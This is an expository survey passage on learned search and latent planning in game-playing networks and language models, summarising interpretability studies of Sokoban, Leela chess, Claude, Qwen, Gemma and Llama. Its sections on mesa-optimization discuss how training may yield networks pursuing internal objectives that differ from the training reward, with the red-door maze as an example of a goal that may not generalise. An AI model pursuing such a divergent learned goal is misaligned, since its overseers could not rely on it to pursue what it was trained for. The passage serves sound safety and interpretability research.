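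Replacing the evaluator gives the program a new goal immediately. Suppose the players switch to a variant of chess in which each tries to get checkmated. The pieces move as before, so the model of consequences stays the same. If someone reverses the sign of every evaluation, the totals in the table become −0.212 for A, −0.106 for B and 0.517 for C, and the search explores C on its next pass. The reversed scores would be crude, because the network learned to evaluate positions from games in which both sides played to win. The suggested probabilities would also still favour moves that suit ordinary chess. But the search would correctly score any checkmate it reached for the new goal, without retraining. Asking the route program for the shortest route instead of the quickest changes its goal in the same way.

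More search makes a program better at reaching positions that its evaluator scores highly. If the evaluator overrates some kind of position, a longer search may find more ways to reach it.

### Moving search into training

A developer can make a game-playing program stronger by using more computation during training or during play. Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using AlphaZero-style programs that play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could use about 15 times less computation during play and remain equally strong. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

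The rate comes from boards of at most 9 by 9 cells and may differ for other games. A program trains once but searches at every move, so extra training saves computation overall when the program will play many games. The exchange also assumes that the goal stays the same. The computation used in training has gone into one way of winning at Hex, but a search program can use its next search for a different goal.

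The exchange is possible because a network can learn to output what a search would have chosen, a form of distillation. AlphaZero does this throughout its training. In the example above, the network suggested A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search tried them in proportions of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Training moves the network's suggestions towards those proportions, and the next search starts from the improved ones.

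Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took distillation much further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They used Stockfish, a leading chess program that relies on search, to produce about 15 billion scores for the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to predict a move's score from the position alone. To play, the network scores each legal move once and chooses the one with the highest score. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was lower, at 2299, and it remained weaker than Stockfish.

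The network can't be a table of Stockfish's answers. At 2 bits per parameter, a rough figure from language models, it could store about 540 million bits, or 0.04 bits for each of the 15 billion scores. It also plays well in positions that never occurred in training, which most games soon reach. As with new path-star graphs, this rules out a complete table but not a large collection of patterns. The network may also do some look-ahead within its 16 layers. Experiments on the internals of Leela, another chess network, have found signs of this.

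The network resembles a lookup table in that its training fixed what its scores are for. Choosing the move with the lowest score could make it play badly. But its scores are based on the assumption that both sides will keep playing to win, so they are a poor guide to the variant in which both try to lose. A search program with the right evaluator could play that variant at once, while the network would need new scores and further training.

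The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It judged individual moves very well but didn't carry a plan from one move to the next, so when several moves all seemed almost certain to win, it could keep switching between ways to win without ever delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the moves in such positions.

### Extra computation in language models

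Language models most often use extra computation at run time by writing a longer chain of thought. How much this helps depends on the task, much as the theory of fixed depth suggests. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped only on benchmarks that seem to need a long series of dependent steps, and not on tasks within TC⁰. It also cites a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of them when trained to write out its steps, but 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

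A model can also make many short attempts in parallel and take the most common answer, which helped Nakamura and colleagues' models with mathematics. But if a problem takes 50 dependent steps and every attempt stops after ten, voting can't supply the missing steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) shows that for problems about whether nodes of a graph are connected, one long chain of reasoning can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones.

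If a program tests each of a model's attempts and keeps one that passes, the program and model together perform an explicit search. The model generates the attempts and the tests evaluate them, so replacing the tests changes which attempt the program keeps. A single chain of thought has no separate evaluator to replace, because the model uses the same parameters to generate each step, evaluate it and determine when to stop. A new prompt can give the model a different goal, but the evaluation still depends on what the model learned in training.

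## Planning learned inside game-playing networks

The designers of AlphaZero wrote its search procedure by hand. A network could also learn to search on its own if searching were the best way to do well in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave reasons to expect this before anyone had a clear example. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If a trained network does the searching itself, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

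### Why training might produce search

The main argument concerns variety. Suppose a system will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of selection, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Part of the budget can go into building a search procedure that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. If building it costs f(x) bits, training has to spread the rest over all N situations, so each situation receives

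(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Take a budget of 1,000 bits and suppose, purely for illustration, that f(x) = x². With two situations the best value of x is 1, and search raises the total only from 500 bits to 500.5. With 40 situations the best value is 20, and the total rises from 25 bits to 35.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that nothing learned for one situation helps in another, which biases the result towards search. In a real game, many rules of thumb work in most positions.

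Compression is another reason to expect networks to learn search. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more information than describing a general method for solving mazes, so training that favours compact solutions might produce the general method even from a single maze. A table that learns each output separately could never be an optimizer.

A small network has little room for stored responses, which favours a compact procedure, but a large one can represent more procedures, and gradual training may reach one of them more easily. Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory between steps to favour search, because it gives a network more time to finish a computation. They expected pressure for quick answers to favour stored heuristics. They were making theoretical predictions, and thought learned optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The best-studied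 candidate is a network design that DeepMind researchers published in January of that year.

### A Sokoban network that forms plans

Guez and colleagues called their design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Each layer holds a grid of activations that matches the Sokoban board, with 32 numbers for every square, and updates each square's numbers mainly from those of its neighbours. The version that later researchers examined most closely has three layers and runs them three times before every move, for nine successive layer updates. It carries its activations over from one move to the next, so a computation can begin at one move and continue at the next.

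Training was model-free, meaning the network had no separate program for predicting what a move would do. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

Guez and colleagues also compared this network with a smaller version that had one layer, run once per move. After training on 10,000 levels, the larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller one did 33.5 points worse. The larger network evidently didn't use its extra capacity to memorise levels. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%. But the larger network had about 300,000 more parameters and did about three times as much computation, so either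 or both could explain its advantage. Other versions suggest that both matter. Running a single layer nine times worked less well than running three layers three times. Nine different layers run once learned more slowly but ended up solving more medium-difficulty levels, 94% against 91.5%.

Variety had a more complicated effect than in the toy model. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on more levels did. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels for a network to work up to the hard ones. Variety may therefore help a network learn the game at all, whether or not it also favours search over stored responses.

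None of these results shows what happens inside the network. Bush and colleagues investigated that in three stages, using a three-layer network they had trained on 250 million moves.

The first stage used the probes for future box pushes and similar ones for whether the player would later step onto a square. Each probe's possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The simplest probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, and had just 160 adjustable parameters. The table gives F1 scores for the second layer, averaged over the five answers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer.

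| What the probe reads | Player's future steps | Future box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Visible board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network's activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Widening the view helped the probes that read the board far more than those that read the network, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square at that square. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes that predicted its move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better when they read the network than when they read the visible board, so its plans seem to be organized by location rather than as a sequence of moves.

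The researchers watched these arrows change as the network computed. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box and its target. Over the next internal steps, a longer route replaced this one in the activations. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route shifted to a different target. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time.

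These levels were hand-built examples, so they show that revision happens but not how often. The researchers also tested the network on 1,000 levels where they held the player still for the first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra internal steps. The probes' readings became steadily more accurate during the wait. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the plan improving. But this accuracy measures how well the plan matches what the network goes on to do, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad plan.

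In the final stage, Bush and colleagues tried to change the network's plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction where the long route began. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns of similar strength from untrained probes.

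| Layer changed | Player's path | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls varied widely across untrained probes, but the gap is large in the third layer for both kinds of level. The evidence for box routes is much weaker in the first layer.

In another set of 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor the player needs to enter. The network solved none of these levels at its normal speed, but it solved most of them when it had extra steps to plan. Writing the missing part of the plan into its activations also let it solve levels it otherwise failed.

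Plans and the benefit of thinking time also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves. Copies with more readable plans also solved more additional levels when given five extra thinking steps. Many things improve during training, so this correlation would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the interventions. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the benefit from eight extra thinking steps appeared within 70 million training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to plan medium levels quickly enough without the extra steps.

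### How the weights build a plan

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of that process to individual weights. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square on the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers found that 59 of them carry the plan, which they call path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

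If a box has to travel two squares down and two squares right, the network first marks short pieces of route beside the box and the target. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend these pieces. One kind copies a "right" value to the next square along, and a weaker kind turns a route from right to down. Matching kernels work backward from the target, and the pieces join where they meet.

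Walls and targets add negative values that stop a route from extending further. If a route meets an obstacle, the kernels carry the negative values back along the route and erase it. This form of backtracking lets an alternative take over. When two good routes remain, such as down then right and right then down, the directions suppress each other at the box's square until only the stronger one remains active. After the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. Separate long-term channels hold the route of a box that will cross a square later, so that it doesn't compete with the route of a box crossing the same square now.

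To test their classification of the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, contained the same kinds of kernels.

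The kernels are the same at every square, so they can build routes on boards that the network has never seen. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the strength of its extension kernels by 1.4. One solved level doesn't establish a success rate, but a collection of stored responses to small boards would be unlikely to work on a board this large.

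Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They argue that its path channels act partly as a measure of value, with targets contributing positive values and obstacles negative ones. This learned measure differs from the training reward, which penalized each step, because the channel values don't record the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it connects to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

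Whether this meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads the requirement for an objective inside the system. The network has no separate part that scores a finished plan, as AlphaZero's evaluator scores a position, and its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of the computation. But it does form, reject and choose between routes to a particular outcome. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the lack of a precise definition would make such cases hard to judge.

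### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program based on the design of AlphaZero. Its policy network learned to match the choices of tree searches guided by an earlier network, whereas the Sokoban network learned from rewards alone. Leela's training does not settle whether the network looks ahead itself or recognises positions in which certain moves tend to be good. Hubinger and colleagues had guessed that, to play chess well without external search, a network would plausibly need something like a tree search inside it.

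In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network with its external search switched off. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares like a token. It chooses a move in a single pass, but its Lichess rating was still above 2600.

The researchers used puzzles that have one winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers altered the board slightly, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations of one square from that run into a run on the original board, a technique called activation patching. Copying the activations for the third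 move's square (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's square and the altered one, the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found one route the information takes. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between positions, in this case the squares of the board. One head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the probability from 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Preventing the heads for the relevant piece from carrying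 information out of the third move's square had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe could predict the third move, which is the player's second, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

This evidence comes from positions where look-ahead was most likely. The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. The experiments also followed only one line of play, whereas search involves comparing several.

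Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined longer and alternative lines of play. The network's activations contained information about moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, but better than with a random network. The fifth move's square often had a measurable effect on the choice of first move, but in some types of puzzle it had almost none.

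To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the activations for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is consistent with the two lines competing partly on what happens later. Such competition brings the network closer to search, although an external search explores far more than two lines.

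The twelfth-layer head handled third and fifth moves in similar ways when the pattern of captures was the same. Cruz sees this as a sign of a general mechanism, but acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may partly overlap, since a network could recognise a familiar pattern of captures and use it to predict a later move, and that prediction could then affect its present move. The account of individual weights in the Sokoban network is clearer evidence of planning because it includes the steps that extend and reject a route.

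### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

Leela's network sometimes finds the right move but then plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows this by converting the activations after each layer into a choice of move. The full network solved 88.6% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, the activations after an earlier layer had given the right move. The researchers call such puzzles "forgotten" and collected 8,648 of them, keeping only those in which the network could find the rest of the winning line when given the first move.

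An earlier layer might have found the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues, this time on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move and the connection in the twelfth-layer head again had outsized effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network still seemed to be looking ahead, but the look-ahead didn't determine its move.

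The right move led to a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. The network has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this output gave the player better chances after the right move than after the move the network chose. The network thus had the information needed for a better decision in two forms.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used an older version of Stockfish to measure king safety and threats, and found that the early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves while the late layers favoured safer ones. They then calculated which change to the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it shortly before the final layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.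 On the original 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering only lets the network play an answer it had already found, because the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves more often than ordinary games do, so making the network bolder would help with both kinds of puzzle.

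In ordinary play, the late layers do far more good than harm. In a tournament between versions that took their moves from different layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier had 1670. The network probably forgot the puzzle solutions because it learned caution from ordinary positions and applied it to puzzles where caution was wrong. The training target doesn't explain the forgetting. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so training would have favoured that move if the positions had come up.

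A planning mechanism can therefore affect a network's behaviour without determining it. Jenner and colleagues had shown that look-ahead influences Leela's choice, and in the forgotten puzzles it still raises the probability of the right move, but not by enough for Leela to play it. Even a complete description of the look-ahead would lead to the wrong prediction of the network's move in these positions unless it also covered whatever competes with the look-ahead. If the goal is to win the game, the network also falls short of full goal-directedness in the sense used by Everitt and colleagues, because it fails to use an ability that would help it win.

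### What the experiments did not vary

The Sokoban network fits the hypothesis of Hubinger and colleagues well. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of different levels, could store intermediate results, and learned a compact procedure that works across levels. But one success doesn't establish which of these conditions was necessary. Finding out would require training several networks that differ in only one respect, such as size, variety of levels or memory, and examining the internals of each.

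Existing studies cover parts of this. Guez and colleagues varied network size and the number of levels but measured only behaviour. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in Sokoban networks with other arrangements of layers. One of the Sokoban networks had no memory between moves, so memory may help planning without being essential. Bush and colleagues did not vary the factors systematically, and they left the roles of network design and game rules to future work. The causal experiments on Leela used only one network size, so they can't show whether look-ahead appears, deepens or gains more control over the output as a network grows.

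Bush and colleagues could redirect a box along a different route, but they counted the change as a success only if all the boxes still reached their targets, so the objective stayed the same. A stronger test of the goal would be to reward one copy of the network for filling the targets and another for keeping them empty, then compare the two. If the route-building kernels were alike in both and only the signals from the targets differed, the planning machinery would be at least partly separate from the goal. If everything differed, the goal would be part of the planning machinery.

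The Sokoban network shows some evidence of a goal that survives changed circumstances. When the researchers made a wall appear across its planned route partway through a level, the network formed another route to a target. It also planned for extra boxes, and it planned routes on boards where the researchers had removed the player, although on some of these boards the plan later vanished. The boxes and targets kept their familiar appearance in all these tests.

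Hubinger and colleagues describe a network trained in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward there, so only a maze with blue doors can show which one the network learned to pursue. Similarly, the Sokoban results don't show whether the network would still head for the right squares if the targets looked different.

None of these studies shows a goal that carries over outside the game. The Sokoban network can only move a player around a grid, and Leela's network can only choose a move for a given chess position. Neither has a second task in which the same goal could reappear.

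## Planning inside language models of different sizes

A language model acts only by writing the next token, so it plans when it chooses a word now because of what it will write later. It can write the plan out in a chain of thought, or it can plan only in its activations, which researchers call latent planning. Unlike the networks that look ahead in Sokoban and chess, a language model is first trained only to predict the next token of text.

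### Reading a future word is not enough

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that being able to predict a model's future word from its activations is not evidence of planning. Their example is a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has just written 4, a probe could easily predict from its activations that it will write 8 two steps later. But the model doesn't need to plan the 8, since each number follows from the one before.

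Under one definition, a model plans latently only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to write that word more than one token ahead (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", that is forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the example probably involves no backward planning.

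Hanna and Ameisen also found that a probe can predict a model's later output from activations that have little effect on that output when replaced. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In one model, Llama-3 8B, probes reading the last token of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, that different animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the original animal didn't change. The plan might have been spread over several tokens, which this test would miss. But the models wrote phrases such as "a small, curious fox", in which the words before the animal would suit many animals, so planning ahead would have helped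 little.

Probes for the options a model rejects are also hard to interpret. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on short path-finding problems, a model's activations shared 7.6 times as much information with a correct route it did not take as with an unrelated decoy. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that the model may have worked out where the other route leads, but it may also have only encoded the map, or the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the route. In one of Sion's own experiments, a probe could infer the unchosen option by elimination once it had identified the chosen one. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different probe might have found it.

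### Rhymes in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provided the first causal evidence of latent planning in a large language model as it writes poetry. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. To make its activations easier to interpret, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using millions of units called features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as rabbits. The researchers could then strengthen or suppress a concept in the original model and see what changed.

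Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to find the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that token, the model tended to end the line with "habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at other tokens. These results meet the condition for forward planning.

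The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like" in the middle of the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. The planned word therefore shaped the words before it, as backward planning requires.

Researchers injected a word into Claude's planning in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, when they injected "green" after a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% figure measures how well the model can use a plan that someone else supplies. The researchers found planned words that the model had chosen itself in only about half the poems they examined. It may not have planned in the others, or their method may have missed the relevant features. They say the method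 gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their results show that Claude can plan a rhyme but not how often it does.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. They translated its activations at the line break into text, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", and converted the result back into activations. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Anthropic has not published either model's parameter count, and two models would be little evidence of a trend even if it had.

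### An accountant at 14 billion parameters

Hanna and Ameisen looked for a trend across model sizes in Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They examined the internals of five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their main task, a model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model has to write "an" first, and "an" is right only because of the word that comes next.

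The set contained 458 such descriptions, of professions and everyday objects, and 353 of them called for "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore measured recall separately for each article, meaning how often the model wrote that article when it was the correct one. All five models had recall above 80% for "a", but they differed greatly on "an".

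| Parameters | Recall of "an" | Planning features active when "an" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | zero, because they always wrote "a" | very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | intermediate, and higher in the larger model | many in successes, notably fewer in failures |
| 14 billion | above 80% | many in both successes and failures |

The smaller models failed even when they could work out the answer. In a second task, models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". When the researchers supplied the verb, even the smallest models gave the right number almost every time, whether the verb was right or wrong. When they had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the number in time to make the verb agree with it.

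The planning features in the table are those active at the last word of the prompt that represent the expected answer or make the model more likely to write it. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated others that raised the probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested the effect of planning features by changing them. When a model had chosen the right article, setting its planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had chosen the wrong one, multiplying them by five raised that probability sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. As a control, they changed randomly chosen features. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five did not help.

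These results could have a simpler explanation, which is that the numbers representing "accountant" inside the model happen to resemble those that make it write "an". Strengthening one would then directly strengthen the other, without the model using the planned word to work out the article. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. Deleting the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the planning features' benefit must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those for choosing between "a" and "an".

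A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, so choosing "an" would only be the start of writing it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found similar planning features.

Hanna and Ameisen describe the planning mechanisms in the 4B and 8B models as nascent. These models seem to connect the planned word to the article, since strengthening the planned word's features corrects the article, but they often don't activate those features strongly enough. In this range, greater size appears to make planning more reliable rather than introduce it all at once.

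The 14B model was the smallest to do well on both English tasks, although the 8B model had already mastered the choice between "is" and "are". But in a similar Spanish task, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, no model's recall of "la" exceeded 60%, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan for one common construction at a time instead of acquiring a general ability. The planning is also very simple, since the model settles on one answer and adjusts the word before it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that it compares several possible sentences, as a search would.

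### Rhymes in smaller open models

Couplets require a longer plan, because the rhyme may be eight or more tokens away. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme for about 60% of the first lines that Hanna and Ameisen gave it. Features for the rhyme sound, such as "-ayed", were active at the end of the first line, but the model usually wrote most of the second line without using them. Near the end of that line, other features made it attend back to the sound, and it produced a matching word.

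To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The wording of the second line often changed too, but not necessarily to prepare for the rhyme. To check, the researchers removed the last word from both the new line and the original, and had the model finish each while they kept promoting the new rhyme. If the wording had changed to prepare for that rhyme, the new line should have been easier to finish with it, but the model did about equally well with both.

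Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that seemed to plan short phrases, such as "in the night". They strengthened these features while the models continued ordinary stories. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the intended word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion, reporting planning in all 23 open models they tested. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations after lines ending in one rhyme and after lines ending in the other. They then added this difference to the model's activations at a single token at the end of a first line. In one case, this changed Gemma2 9B's output from "Soaring above where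 true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The test for backward planning gave the model only the second line of the couplet, with the last word removed, and had it fill in that word. Without the first line, the model had no direct information about the rhyme. It still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must have been leading towards it. Lines written after an intervention led towards the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led towards the original one.

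The difference between the two tests may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept promoting the new rhyme while the model finished the second, so the model could find the rhyme even if the line had prepared for it poorly. Maar and colleagues' test removes that help and can detect weaker preparation. But beating chance is a low standard, because a line can make a rhyme somewhat more likely without having been built around a particular word.

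Maar and colleagues tried to make models end a line with "light" rather than "night", or the reverse, but they could change the probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. These results support a more modest interpretation, in which Gemma2 9B seems to plan mainly for a sound, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan for the exact word "rabbit". Maar and colleagues also found that planning became stronger with size, so the main disagreement is about the model size at which it begins.

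The model size at which planning appears probably depends on the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B planned on some programming problems and improvised on others, with no clear rule for which. Gemma also improvised on a poem for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, and it sometimes planned towards a wrong answer.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

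*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether planning simply grows with the amount of information about the future in a model's activations, which would make probes a reasonable way to track it. The test used couplets and 14 models from the Qwen3 (up to 32 billion parameters), Gemma-3 (up to 27 billion) and Llama-3 (up to 70 billion) families. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude's plan, and from those at the first token of the second line. The more accurate the line-break probe is compared with the other, the more the model concentrates information about the rhyme at the line break.

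This difference grew with size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller models but clear in each family's largest model. All three families would seem to develop the same kind of planning as they grow if judged by probes alone.

Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used this information. They copied the activations at one token, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme into the original run. The table shows how often the second line then followed the other poem's rhyme, for the smallest and largest model in each family and two in between.

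| Model | Replaced at last word of first line | Replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on what it had stored at the line break. The influence on the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing what those heads carried between the two tokens changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, almost as often as replacing everything at the line break in the most effective single layer (63%).

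The other models' line breaks contained information about the rhyme, yet replacing it had almost no effect. These models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which doesn't require a plan. If someone changes "fright" to "fear" there, a model can look back and find "fear" when it needs a rhyme. The same concern applies to many of Maar and colleagues' interventions, which worked best at the last word. However, their test with the first line removed gives separate evidence that the wording prepares for the rhyme.

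The results at the line break don't show that the other models never plan, because those models could store a plan elsewhere. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so even for Gemma-3 27B they tested the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions and not the second. Each percentage comes from just five pairs of poems, with 20 attempts on each pair, but the gap between 67% and the other models' results is too large for the small sample to explain.

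Size doesn't explain which models use the line break. Gemma-3 27B uses it, but Llama-3 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters, doesn't. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in the smaller Gemma2 9B. Something in the design or training of certain Gemma models may be responsible, but neither team identified it.

### What prediction and size can produce

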